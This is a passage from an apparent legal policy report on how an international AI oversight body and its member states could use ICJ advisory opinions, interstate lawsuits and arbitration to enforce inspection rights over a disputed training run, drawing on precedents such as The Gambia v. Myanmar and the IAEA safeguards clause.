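The Court also gave "great weight" to what the ILO's supervisory committees had said about the convention over several decades. An AI body would have a similar advantage before the Court if it had published consistent rulings on its military exemption for ten years. But its first serious dispute could easily come in its first year, when it would have no rulings to cite.

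In their dissents, Peter Tomka said the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, and Xue Hanqin called the reasoning human rights advocacy. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but doubts the reasoning. The dissenters' criticism would matter for any AI treaty that left a term such as "military" undefined, because judges would have to define it and the losing state would say it had never agreed to their definition.

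The judges said in the opinion that they were not determining the precise content, scope or conditions of the right to strike, so employers and workers can still argue about which strikes the convention protects. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. These issues remain open partly because the ILO asked a yes-or-no question. If an AI body asked only whether it had a right to inspect, the court could say yes without settling whether that right covered a particular building.

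### Treaties that make opinions binding

States can agree in advance to obey an advisory opinion. Under section 30 of the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, if the UN and a member disagree about the convention, the UN asks the Court for an opinion and both must accept it as "decisive". This gets around Article 34 because the UN formally asks only for advice, though the two sides get something very close to a judgment.

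In the best-known example, Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and then the UN's expert on the independence of judges, criticized the Malaysian courts in a 1995 magazine interview. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken as a UN expert and was therefore immune, but Malaysian judges let the lawsuits continue. The Economic and Social Council asked the ICJ for an opinion in August 1998. In April 1999 the Court held by fourteen votes to one that he was immune, and told Malaysia's government to pass the opinion on to its courts.

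An AI inspector could find herself in the same position if the developer in the worked dispute sued her personally in State A's courts for leaking its secrets. The body could claim immunity for her and use a clause like section 30 to settle whether she was immune, but not whether she had leaked anything.

A state can avoid being bound by an advisory opinion by entering a reservation to the clause that makes it binding. When Romania joined the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, it excluded section 30, which requires parties to accept the Court's opinion as decisive. In 1989 the Economic and Social Council asked the Court about Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian UN expert whose government was stopping him from travelling to Geneva. Romania objected, but the Court answered because the Council had used its ordinary power under Article 96 of the UN Charter. Because of its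 reservation, Romania had no duty to accept the opinion as decisive. An AI treaty's ban on reservations should therefore cover any clause that makes advisory opinions binding.

These clauses also raise a fairness problem, because usually only the organization can request an opinion. The Court faced this problem in a February 2012 opinion about the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency in Rome. An employment tribunal had ruled in favour of Ana Teresa Saez García, whose contract the Fund had refused to renew. The tribunal's rules let the Fund challenge the ruling through a binding advisory opinion but gave her no such right. She also had to submit her statements to the Court through the Fund, her opponent. The Court held no hearing, since it could have heard only one side. It upheld the ruling in her favour, but questioned whether the procedure, which dated from 1946,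 met modern standards of equal access to courts. The ILO, which runs the tribunal, later abolished the procedure.

State A would be better off than Saez García, because states can send the Court their own statements. But State A still couldn't start the case, and the body would choose the wording of the question. Malaysia complained about the wording in the Cumaraswamy case, but the Court answered the question as the Council had put it.

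Article 66 of the 1986 Vienna Convention, on treaties that involve international organizations, offers a fairer model. It covers only disputes about whether a treaty conflicts with the few rules of international law that no treaty may override. A state in such a dispute with an organization can ask the organization or a main UN organ to request an opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. If nobody makes the request, either side can go to arbitration. Governments have been slow to ratify the convention, which needs thirty-five states to enter into force, but an AI treaty could borrow the mechanism. The treaty could require the council to forward a question to the Court within ten days of a request from either side, and allow arbitration if the council failed to do so.

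### How long an opinion takes

The Court needs from several months to almost three years. The table rounds the time from the request to the opinion.

| Subject of the request | Asked | Answered | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO question on nuclear weapons | September 1993 | July 1996 | 34 |
| Right to strike | November 2023 | May 2026 | 30 |
| Climate change | March 2023 | July 2025 | 28 |
| Agricultural fund employee | April 2010 | February 2012 | 21 |
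| Chagos Islands | June 2017 | February 2019 | 20 |
| Israel's practices in the occupied Palestinian territory | December 2022 | July 2024 | 19 |
| Western Sahara | December 1974 | October 1975 | 10 |
| Israel's duties towards UN agencies | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 |
| Cumaraswamy's immunity | August 1998 | April 1999 | 9 |
| Mazilu's immunity | May 1989 | December 1989 | 7 |

The Court answered the two immunity questions faster than any others in the table, probably because each concerned one person and one treaty. The climate request, which CIL's *The ICT Bulletin* (2025) dates to 29 March 2023, asked about every state's obligations under several treaties and general international law. An AI body should keep its question closer in scope to the immunity questions.

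Asking the Court to treat a request as urgent does not guarantee a quick answer. The ILO asked for an urgent answer and waited two and a half years. Written statements and comments took the first ten months, and the hearing came nearly thirteen months later. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked with the "utmost urgency" about getting food and medical supplies to civilians in Gaza, and the answer took ten months. The Court can work much faster. In 1988, it took fifty-five days to answer a narrow question about the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States.

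### The worked dispute as a question to the Court

If the oversight body had a standing authorization like the IAEA's, its council could meet after the guards turned the inspectors away and file a question on day 6. If the Court moved as fast as it did in 1988, the opinion would arrive on day 61, with a month of the training run left. It would arrive on day 309 at the pace of the urgent request of December 2024, and on day 926 at the pace of the right-to-strike opinion. The body can't plan on getting an opinion by day 61, because the Court has rarely moved that fast.

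How useful the answer is could depend on how the body words the question. If it asks whether the site is military, the judges will need facts that only State A has, and State A can decline to take part, as Russia did in 1923. A better question is whether the treaty lets a member refuse entry solely because that member has declared the site military. The judges could answer that from the treaty and the arguments about it, without any facts about the site.

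If the judges answer no, State A and every other member with a site to hide lose their simplest excuse. State A could still refuse to let inspectors in. If the treaty has a clause modeled on section 30 that makes the opinion binding, refusing would be a further breach, but the Court has no inspectors of its own to send. If the judges answer yes, the body learns that the exemption is a loophole and that only an amendment will close it. Either answer is likely to come too late to affect this training run but in time for a later one.

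The body also could not expect the Court to issue interim orders while preparing its opinion. In lawsuits between states, the Court can issue such orders, called provisional measures, which are binding and protect each side's rights until the judgment. It has never issued them in an advisory case.

State A's own complaint, that the body exceeded its powers by demanding entry, suits this route better because it has no deadline. But State A would have to persuade the council or the General Assembly to request the opinion. A case from 1960 is an encouraging precedent. Liberia and Panama had been left off the safety committee of the UN's new maritime organization, although they had two of the largest merchant fleets by registration. The organization's assembly asked the Court whether the election had followed the treaty, and the Court said it had not. The opinion was not binding, but the organization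 dissolved the committee and elected another. An AI body that wanted its members' trust would have good reason to follow an unfavorable opinion too.

State B can't ask the Court for an opinion on its own either. It could campaign for the General Assembly to request one, as Mauritius did over Chagos, but it would need a majority of the states voting there. The developer has even less chance of getting an opinion. The body could ask whether its treaty made it liable for leaks, but it would be seeking advice on whether to pay the developer, and the developer could not make it ask.

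## A member state suing in the body's place

The oversight body can't sue at the ICJ, but its member states can. If the AI treaty has a compromissory clause, which sends disputes to the court, one member may sue another over a breach even if the breach did it no particular harm. The Gambia sued Myanmar this way in 2019, with the backing of an international organization, and won in November 2026. The interim order took ten weeks and the judgment took seven years, so only an interim order could come in time to affect a ninety-day training run.

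### Duties owed to every member

Besides consent, a state that sues at the ICJ needs a right of its own that the other side has violated. This usually prevents states from suing over breaches that affect only others. If one state fails to repay a loan from another, for example, a third can't sue over it. But some treaties contain duties that each party owes to all the others in common, and any party may complain of a breach. Lawyers call these duties *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all the parties".

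The Court was slow to accept this. In 1951 it wrote that parties to the Genocide Convention had no interests of their own in it, only a common one. Lanovoy and Cohen (2025), in *Climate Change Before International Courts and Tribunals*, find that the statement had no practical effect for decades. In 1966 the Court dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia, because neither had a right of its own at stake. The president's casting vote broke a seven-to-seven tie. In 1970 the Court said that every state has a legal interest in certain duties, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. But it did not clearly let a state sue over a common treaty duty until Belgium v. Senegal in 2012.

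That case concerned Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad who had lived in Senegal since 1990. The Convention against Torture requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to prosecute or extradite him. Belgium requested Habré's extradition in 2005, but Senegal neither extradited nor tried him. When Belgium sued in 2009, Senegal replied that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes.

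The Court reasoned that all parties to the convention shared its aim of preventing torture and stopping torturers from escaping trial, so each had an interest in the others investigating and prosecuting suspects, whatever the victims' nationality. Each party therefore owed those duties to all the others, and any of them could demand an end to a breach. Requiring a special injury would in many cases leave no state able to complain. The judges admitted Belgium's main claims by fourteen votes to two, without deciding whether Belgium had a special connection with the victims. They ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay unless it extradited him, and a special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

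This reasoning fits an AI treaty imperfectly. Members would have many interests of their own, since they could profit from slowing down a foreign competitor. State A could argue that the limit on training runs, unlike a ban on torture, is a bargain between rivals, but that argument might help State B. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them counts as injured. The Commission's example is a disarmament treaty, and a limit on training runs works in much the same way, because each member holds back only if the others do. The Court's July 2025 climate opinion also helps State B, because it treated duties under the main climate treaties as owed to all parties, even though those treaties regulate emissions rather than atrocities.

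The founders can avoid the argument by including one sentence: "Each Party owes the obligations in this Agreement to all other Parties, and any Party may invoke their breach."

### The Gambia and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In May 2018 the foreign ministers of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which has fifty-seven member states, set up a committee on accountability for these crimes, chaired by The Gambia. By Myanmar's account, the committee recommended a lawsuit in February 2019, the ministers endorsed it in March and a summit of leaders approved it in May. On 11 November The Gambia filed the case in its own name, under the ICJ clause of the Genocide Convention.

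The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) records Myanmar's objection that the real applicant was the OIC, which Article 34(1) excludes. Myanmar pointed to a press release from The Gambia's lawyers, which said that the OIC had appointed The Gambia to bring the case and that The Gambia was acting on behalf of all fifty-seven members. Myanmar also claimed that the OIC paid the whole legal bill from a special fund that its secretary-general helped to control. The Gambia replied that it had sought the OIC's support, that its own government had decided to sue, and that the OIC's charter gave the organization no power to order it to litigate.

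The judges treated The Gambia as the real applicant because it was a UN member and a party to the convention, and it said it had a dispute with Myanmar about its own rights as a party. A state is still the applicant even if an organization proposed the suit and provided money and political support, and the state's motives are irrelevant. Myanmar argued in the alternative that the arrangement was an abuse of process. The judges found no evidence of abuse, and said they would reject an otherwise valid claim on that ground only in exceptional circumstances.

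Myanmar also argued that only an injured state could sue, and that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees. The Court applied its reasoning from Belgium v. Senegal to the Genocide Convention. It added that The Gambia didn't need to show that any victims were its nationals, since the victims of genocide are often citizens of the state that commits it. The judges unanimously rejected Myanmar's objections about the OIC, a reservation and the existence of a dispute, and upheld The Gambia's right to sue by fifteen votes to one.

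On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for doing so. The judgment is final, but the case continues. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), Myanmar must report within two years on its steps to let the Rohingya return, and propose compensation where restitution cannot fully repair the harm.

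The 2026 judgment also widened what an uninjured state can ask for. According to *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, such a state may seek restitution and compensation for the victims. State B would mostly want the training run to stop. If it won after the run had finished, it might argue that restitution required deleting the model, though it would have no precedent for that.

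### What can stop the suit

The Court can decide only a dispute that already exists when the applicant files. The Marshall Islands lost its nuclear disarmament case against Britain in October 2016 on this point. It had said at a conference in Mexico in 2014 that the nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal duties, but it had not said what Britain itself had done wrong. The Court held that Britain could not have known the two countries were in dispute. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The Marshall Islands lost similar cases against India and Pakistan the same day, by nine votes to seven.

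The Gambia avoided this problem by sending Myanmar a diplomatic note on 11 October 2019 that accused it of violating the Genocide Convention. It filed its case thirty-one days later. Myanmar never replied to the note, then argued that the Court could not infer a dispute from its silence. The Court disagreed, because otherwise any state could block a lawsuit by refusing to answer accusations. The judges also relied on the two governments' speeches at the UN about reports by a UN fact-finding mission. An AI body's published inspection reports could help establish a dispute in the same way, but a claimant should still send its own note.

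The Court won't decide a case if it must first judge the conduct of a state that isn't taking part. The rule comes from a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome during the Second World War. The gold belonged to Albania's national bank, and Italy wanted it as compensation for Albania's seizure of the bank. Italy sued France, Britain and the United States, which controlled the gold. The Court could not award Italy the gold without first deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not agreed to the case.

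This rule applies even when the duty breached is owed to all states. In 1995 the Court declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to rule on whether Indonesia's occupation was lawful, even though it accepted that the duty to respect self-determination was owed to all states. State A could rely on the rule if the data centre's chips belonged to the army of an ally outside the treaty. State B should therefore complain only about what State A did itself, starting with the refusal at the gate. The rule applies only if the Court has to decide the ally's responsibility before it can decide State A's, not if the ruling would merely embarrass the ally.

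In the Marshall Islands cases, Judge Peter Tomka thought there was a dispute but would still have dismissed the claims, because the Court couldn't assess one nuclear power's record on disarmament talks without the others present. Claims under an AI treaty that only required states to "pursue negotiations" on limits could be dismissed for the same reason. A duty to admit inspectors would avoid this problem, because each state can perform or break it alone.

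State A's own reservation to the ICJ clause would end the case, but a third state's would not. When The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, Myanmar argued that Bangladesh's reservation to the convention's ICJ clause barred The Gambia too. The Court said Bangladesh's position did not affect other parties' right to sue.

**The lack of a willing applicant** is probably the most serious of these obstacles, and careful drafting can't remove it entirely. Tom Ruys, a legal scholar whom Lanovoy and Cohen quote, finds that states are generally reluctant to bring such cases, for political and economic reasons and because they fear accusations in return. The Gambia is thousands of miles from Myanmar and had little to lose by suing it, but a member that buys its chips or cloud computing from State A could lose a lot. A member with large data centres of its own might also not want the Court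 to define "military site" strictly.

States that don't want to sue can still help. Eleven intervened in The Gambia's case to give their views on what the convention means, without becoming parties. The Court's interpretation on those issues binds them too, as Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) points out.

### The case against letting any member sue

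Judge Xue Hanqin voted against the majority on this question in both 2012 and 2022. She thinks that sharing an interest in a treaty doesn't by itself give a state the right to sue over it. States may join the torture and genocide conventions while refusing the Court's jurisdiction, which suggests to her that those treaties don't depend on lawsuits by every member. Serge Sur, whom Senegal had appointed to the bench for the Belgian case, also voted against the majority. Their objection is strongest when a treaty doesn't say who may sue, and judges had to work that out for both conventions. It would be much weaker against an AI treaty that stated the right and banned reservations to it.

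Myanmar raised a more practical worry, that disputes would multiply and distant states would take decisions away from the state with the most at stake. Some more cases did follow. The 2022 ruling helped make South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza possible, according to the International Bar Association's *ICJ hears Rohingya genocide allegations in case expected to set legal precedent* (2026). Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in 2023. These are still few cases, given that each of the two conventions has more than 150 member states.

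The risk of abuse would be greater under an AI treaty. A state could sue a competitor to delay its models or find out what its laboratories were doing. Requiring a non-compliance finding before any lawsuit would filter out such claims, but it would let State A stop the case by lobbying the body's council. A better filter is the Court's power to reject weak requests for interim orders, which it has used several times.

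### What the body can contribute

Article 34(2) also allows the Court to ask an international organization for information about a case, and requires the Court to receive information that the organization presents on its own initiative. Under Article 69 of the Court's rules, an organization that volunteers information must file it before the written stage closes. If the meaning of an organization's founding treaty is in question in a case, Article 34(3) requires the registrar to notify the organization and send it the written arguments. The organization may then submit written observations.

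Organizations don't always use their right to comment on a case. The Court notified the UN of The Gambia's case and, in October 2021, asked whether it wanted to comment on Myanmar's objections. The UN declined ten days later. An AI body should decide in advance who may approve a submission, so that State A can't block it.

The body's evidence would probably matter more than its legal opinions. The Court prefers evidence from people with direct knowledge of events. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert at the hearings in January 2026, according to *ICJ*, a page by the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM). State B could call the inspectors whom the guards turned away, if the body waived the inspectors' immunity. Their testimony could prove that the guards refused them entry, but not what was happening inside the building.

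To show that State A was carrying out a prohibited run, State B could rely on the Court's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. Britain had sued Albania over mines in the channel that had damaged two British warships and killed forty-four sailors. Britain could not search for proof on Albanian territory, so the Court allowed it to rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. State B could likewise draw inferences from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images of cooling equipment. But the Court didn't treat Albania's control of the area as proof of guilt, and State A's silence alone wouldn't prove that a prohibited run was under way.

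The need for secrecy could limit what the body hands over. State A's lawyers and State B would see everything the judges saw, even though State B's companies might compete with the developer. The body should give the Court its conclusions and measurements but keep model weights and source code out of the file.

The body could also fund the state's case. The Court's 2022 ruling makes such funding legally safe, and a small state without a large legal department would need it for a case that might last seven years.

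### A clause that turns a finding into a lawsuit

The treaty could connect the body's non-compliance finding to a lawsuit along these lines:

> 1. Any Party may submit a dispute about this Agreement to the International Court of Justice. No Party may make a reservation to this article.
> 2. If the Council finds a Party in breach and the breach continues for three days, the Council shall invite the Parties on a standing list of volunteers to bring a case. If none agrees within two days, the Party next in rotation shall bring one.
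> 3. The applicant shall sue in its own name and control the case. The Organization shall pay the applicant's reasonable costs and give it relevant evidence.
> 4. A Party may sue without a finding.

The fourth paragraph makes clear that a member doesn't need the Council's permission to sue, since the second might otherwise imply that it does. The rotation deals with the shortage of applicants, but it creates a legal risk. The Gambia could tell the Court that nobody had the power to order it to sue. A state suing because its turn had come could not say this, so State A would argue that the body was the real applicant. State A would probably lose that argument, since in The Gambia's case the Court asked only whether the applicant was a state suing in its own name over its own rights. Relying on volunteers would still be safer, so the clause uses the rotation only if no member volunteers.

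A European treaty already obliges states to sue each other. Under Article 8 of the 2012 fiscal treaty, if the European Commission reports that a member hasn't written the treaty's budget rule into its national law, one or more of the others must take it to the EU's Court of Justice. The governments agreed that the states holding the EU's rotating presidency would bring the case within three months. Apparently no state has ever had to, so it's hard to know whether a reluctant government would sue. Even if it did, it might file a weak case, or withdraw a good one in return for a trade deal.

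### How long a lawsuit takes

The Court took forty-one months to decide Belgium v. Senegal and eighty-four to rule on genocide in The Gambia's case against Myanmar. Myanmar's preliminary objections suspended the main case for eighteen months, although the Court rejected all of them. South Africa sued Israel in December 2023, and Israel's last written reply isn't due until May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian.

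Provisional measures come much faster. To obtain one of these interim orders, an applicant must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that those rights face irreparable harm before the judgment.

| Case | Days from filing to decision | Decision on interim measures | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany v. United States (1999) | 1 | Do everything possible to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand | Arizona executed him the same day |
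| Ukraine v. Russia (2022) | 18 | Suspend the invasion | Russia continued it |
| South Africa v. Israel (2023) | 28 | Prevent genocidal acts and allow aid into Gaza | The parties disagree about compliance |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar (2019) | 73 | Prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence | The Court later found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence |
| Belgium v. Senegal (2009) | 98 | Refused | Habré stayed in Senegal |
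| Canada and the Netherlands v. Syria (2023) | 161 | Prevent torture | The government fell in December 2024 |

The Court can act within weeks, but it cannot make a state obey. Even its final judgments depend on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never used that power.

### State B against State A

Suppose both states accepted the treaty's ICJ clause without reservations. On day 2, State B sends State A a note alleging that State A is breaking two named articles by refusing entry and letting a prohibited run go ahead. State B asks for an answer within three days. State A repeats that the site is military, which is enough to establish a dispute. If State A didn't reply, State B would have to rely on the answer State A had already given to the body, and might be wise to wait longer before filing. South Africa filed its case eight days after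 its note to Israel.

State B files on day 6 and asks for provisional measures. The Court's president can immediately call on State A to act so that any later order can still have some effect, as President Donoghue did with Russia in March 2022. State B should ask the Court to make State A pause the run, keep the training logs and make no copies of the model outside the site. An order to open the gate would be harder to get, because it would give State B much of what it wants from the final judgment.

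State A's lawyers could instead promise that the site would stay below the treaty's limit. The Court refused Belgium's request in 2009 because Senegal had assured the judges that it would not let Habré leave the country. The judges could see whether Habré was still in Dakar, but they couldn't check the size of a training run at a closed site. State B should argue that State A's promise is worth little unless inspectors can verify it.

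The Court would issue an order on day 24 if it moved as fast as it did in Ukraine's case, on day 34 at the pace of South Africa's and on day 79 at the pace of The Gambia's. In the Syrian case's timeline, the order would come on day 167, long after the run had ended. The judgment would come around day 1,253 at the pace of Belgium's case and around day 2,571 at the pace of The Gambia's.

Even an order on day 79 might come too late. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a copy from day 78 could be nearly as capable as the finished system. If State A obeyed the order and stopped the run, it would still have that copy unless the order also covered it.

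## Arbitration with the body as a party

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let arbitrators decide it and to obey their decision, called an award. The rule that keeps organizations out of the ICJ doesn't apply, so the oversight body and a member could each bring a case against the other, with the body acting in its own name. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has had the right to take most of the states it inspects to arbitration, but it has never done so. A few other organizations have arbitrated with states, mostly about taxes. Those cases took from seven months to about three years, so an AI body would need an arbitration clause with much shorter deadlines.

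### How an agreement creates a tribunal

Article 34 limits who may appear before the International Court of Justice, but it doesn't apply to arbitration. Two parties create an arbitral tribunal by agreement, and anyone with the legal capacity to make that agreement can be a party. Reinisch reports that after the Bernadotte opinion, the UN Secretary-General planned to propose arbitration if negotiations with a state over a dead or injured agent failed. The UN and the state would each appoint one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. No such arbitration seems to have taken place.

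The state still has to consent to arbitration, and states rarely do so once a dispute has begun. The UN's legal office told the International Law Commission that it knew of no case in which the UN had agreed to arbitrate a dispute with a state or another organization after the dispute had arisen. State A would be even less willing, because it could let the ninety days run out. The members of an AI body therefore need to consent in advance, in the treaty.

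If states consent to arbitrate "disputes between the Parties", the clause would leave the body out, because an organization is usually not a party to the treaty that creates it. The founders could name the body in the clause, as the 1971 agreement on the satellite organization INTELSAT did. That agreement covered legal disputes between INTELSAT and its member states, and an annex set out the procedure in detail. Or the body could become a party itself by signing a separate inspection agreement with each member, as the IAEA does.

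### The IAEA's clause

Most of the IAEA's inspection agreements follow its model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The model lists what each agreement "should" provide, and the signed agreements turn these provisions into duties. Under East Germany's agreement, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), unresolved disputes "shall" go to a tribunal if either side asks.

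Paragraphs 20 to 22 of the model set out three steps:

- **Consultation (paragraph 20).** The state and the agency must consult about any question of interpretation or application if either requests it.
- **The Board (paragraph 21).** The state may put the question to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a council of thirty-five governments, which must invite the state to the discussion. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, found that the negotiators cared most about this invitation, because states without a seat on the Board would otherwise have had no say.
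- **Arbitration (paragraph 22).** Either side may send an unsettled dispute to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two elect the chair. Two of the three must agree on every decision, and the decisions bind both sides.

A state can't stop the case by refusing to name its arbitrator, because after thirty days the other side may ask the president of the ICJ to appoint one. The same applies if the first two arbitrators fail to elect a chair within thirty days.

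These default appointments are the most valuable part of the clause. Peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War let the UN Secretary-General name the third member of a disputes commission, but had no rule for a government that refused to name its own member. All three governments refused, and in July 1950 the ICJ held that the Secretary-General could not then appoint the third member. China also named no arbitrator when the Philippines began a case over the South China Sea in 2013, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea let the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea fill the empty seats. He did so, and the arbitrators ruled in July 2016.

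The clause sets no deadline for the president of the ICJ to make appointments or for the tribunal to issue its award. It doesn't mention interim orders, though the tribunal sets its own procedure and could probably claim the power to make them.

Neither the IAEA nor any state had used the arbitration clause of a safeguards agreement when Fisher and Mayhew wrote, and no later use is publicly known. They think a request for arbitration would be intensely political, and that a loss would damage the IAEA's credibility and might lead other states to bring weak cases. Quiet diplomacy has mostly worked instead. But they warn that powers can weaken if they go unused, as the IAEA's right to demand special inspections may have done. The IAEA last invoked that right in 1993, and North Korea refused. They suggest using the arbitration clause when a state hinders inspectors for a long time, which is close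 to what State A is doing.

### Whether arbitrators should review a finding of breach

Paragraph 22 excludes one kind of dispute from arbitration. Under paragraph 19, the Board may find that the agency can't verify that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Arbitrators can't review that finding or the Board's response, which may include reporting the state to the UN Security Council. The exclusion is broad because the Board can make this finding without proving that the state cheated. By Fisher and Mayhew's count, the IAEA had reported six states to the Security Council by 2022, and none of those cases could have gone to arbitration.

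The negotiators made the exclusion so that arbitration would not weaken the agency's power to judge non-compliance. The same reasoning applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. A council that suspects a prohibited training run has to act within weeks, and a state that expected a finding against it could start an arbitration to delay the decision. The arbitrators might also know little about measuring computing power, while the council would have a technical staff.

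The best argument against the exclusion is that a finding of breach is the decision a state most needs to be able to challenge. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly twenty years, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites soon afterwards. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts that Iran accused the agency's director general of partiality. A tribunal might have rejected the charge, which would have given the agency a neutral ruling to cite. Without a tribunal, a government that thinks the Board is biased can only say so in public.

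The exclusion would cause a further problem in an AI treaty. Inspectors who are denied access to a site are always "unable to verify" what is inside. If that were enough for a finding, the council could take almost any dispute about access away from the arbitrators by making such a finding.

Founders can allow review without allowing delay. The IAEA's model already does something similar in paragraph 18, which lets the Board demand urgent action from a state even while a dispute is pending. An AI treaty could say:

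> A Party may submit a Council finding of breach to arbitration within ten days. The finding and any measures based on it remain in force unless the tribunal suspends them. Within sixty days the tribunal shall decide whether the Council had the power to make the finding, followed the required procedure and had a reasonable basis for it in the evidence.

This would be hard on an innocent state, which might face penalties for two months. The tribunal's power to suspend the penalties reduces that risk, and the arrangement seems better than no review.

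### Organizations that went to arbitration

In 2016 Michael Wood, then a member of the International Law Commission, found only four public arbitrations between an organization and a state. Reinisch has since found a few more. All of them are small compared with a dispute over State A's data centre.

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental research organization in Heidelberg, and Germany began disputing the laboratory's tax exemptions and its director's legal status in the late 1970s. A settlement they signed in June 1987 left some issues open, so the director-general requested arbitration under their headquarters agreement. That agreement exempted only the laboratory's official activities, and in June 1990 the arbitrators held that selling meals and lodging was not one of them.

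Euratom, the European atomic energy organization, resolved a dispute with the United Kingdom's Atomic Energy Authority faster. In July 1966, before Britain joined Euratom, they agreed to let a single arbitrator decide whether Euratom staff in Britain owed British income tax. He ruled 229 days later that the staff had to pay, that Euratom had to reimburse them, and that the British authorities had to reimburse Euratom. Parties rarely agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, but here both evidently wanted an answer.

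UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lost an arbitration against France in January 2003 over tax on its retired officials' pensions. The award bound both sides, but France apparently still extended the tax privileges to UNESCO's pensioners later.

**The UN and the United States** never formed a tribunal for their dispute over the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. Their 1947 headquarters agreement sends disputes to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and a third chosen by those two. In December 1987 the US Congress passed a law aimed at closing the mission. The UN said this would break the agreement and named its arbitrator, but the United States named none. The agreement lets the president of the ICJ appoint the third arbitrator, but not one for a side that refuses to name its own, so the UN could not complete the tribunal.

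The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the United States had to arbitrate, and on 26 April 1988 the judges unanimously said it did. The United States still didn't appoint an arbitrator. The dispute ended in the UN's favor that summer, when a federal judge in New York ruled that the new law didn't require the mission to close and the government decided not to appeal. A default appointment rule like the IAEA's would have given the UN a tribunal without US cooperation.

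**The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA)** provides the closest parallel to an arbitration over a finding of breach, although it is a private Swiss foundation not created by treaty. Russia had promised WADA the records of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. WADA concluded that data had been deleted and altered before the records were handed over in January 2019. That December, WADA's executive committee found Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in breach of the world anti-doping code and proposed four years of penalties, including a ban on the Russian flag at the Olympics. RUSADA disputed this, and the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne under rules that both had accepted.

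WADA filed on 9 January 2020, and the arbitrators ruled 343 days later. They upheld the finding and cut the penalties to two years. The case is encouraging for an AI body in one respect, because the arbitrators were able to judge a breach even though the accused side had controlled the evidence. But under WADA's rules the penalties did not take effect until the award. If an AI treaty had the same rule, State A's training run would have ended more than eight months before any penalty began.

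### The Permanent Court of Arbitration

The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague, founded in 1899, is an intergovernmental organization rather than a court. It supplies staff and hearing rooms for arbitrations and can help choose the arbitrators. In 1996 it published one set of rules for disputes between international organizations and states and another for disputes between such organizations and private parties. Each set applies only if the parties adopt it.

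Under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Optional Rules for Arbitration Between International Organizations and Private Parties* (1996), a party that agrees to arbitrate gives up immunity from the tribunal's jurisdiction. It keeps immunity from execution, which protects its property when the winner tries to collect, unless the parties add a waiver. If one of three arbitrators stops taking part, the other two may continue and issue a binding award. An AI treaty should apply this last rule to disputes with states as well, since an arbitrator sympathetic to a state could otherwise stall the case by refusing to take part.

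The Permanent Court of Arbitration had run 54 proceedings involving organizations by 25 April 2023, according to its *Response to the questionnaire on the topic “Settlement of international disputes”*, and 35 of them had begun in the previous seven years. Private parties had brought 49 of the 54, often over jobs and services. In the response's text, two of the other five are between organizations and states and three are between organizations, but the annex lists three between organizations and states and two between organizations.

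None of the three state cases in the annex produced an ordinary award. In one, Denmark, acting for the Faroe Islands, challenged the European Union over herring quotas, and the two sides settled in 2014. In the others, Russia and Ecuador objected to decisions of a South Pacific fisheries commission before special review panels. The panel in Russia's case found in 2013 that the commission had unjustifiably discriminated against Russia. The fisheries treaty gives these panels forty-five days to report, which shows that states will accept a fast review of an organization's decisions. A panel of this kind would suit State A's claim that the body exceeded its powers.

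In the PCA's own staff disputes, a single arbitrator must finish within ninety days of appointment and may charge no more than €5,000. For other cost-sensitive cases, the PCA mentions shortcuts such as deciding on written arguments alone or skipping the exchange of documents. A dispute about who decides whether a site is military could proceed without a long hearing, because it depends mainly on the treaty's text.

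### The Commission's guidelines

The International Law Commission took up disputes involving organizations as a current project in 2022 and appointed August Reinisch to lead it. It is writing guidelines, which will bind nobody. Guidelines 3 to 6 cover disputes between organizations, and between organizations and states. The Commission provisionally adopted them in 2024, and Okowa (2024), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explains how its drafting committee arrived at the wording:

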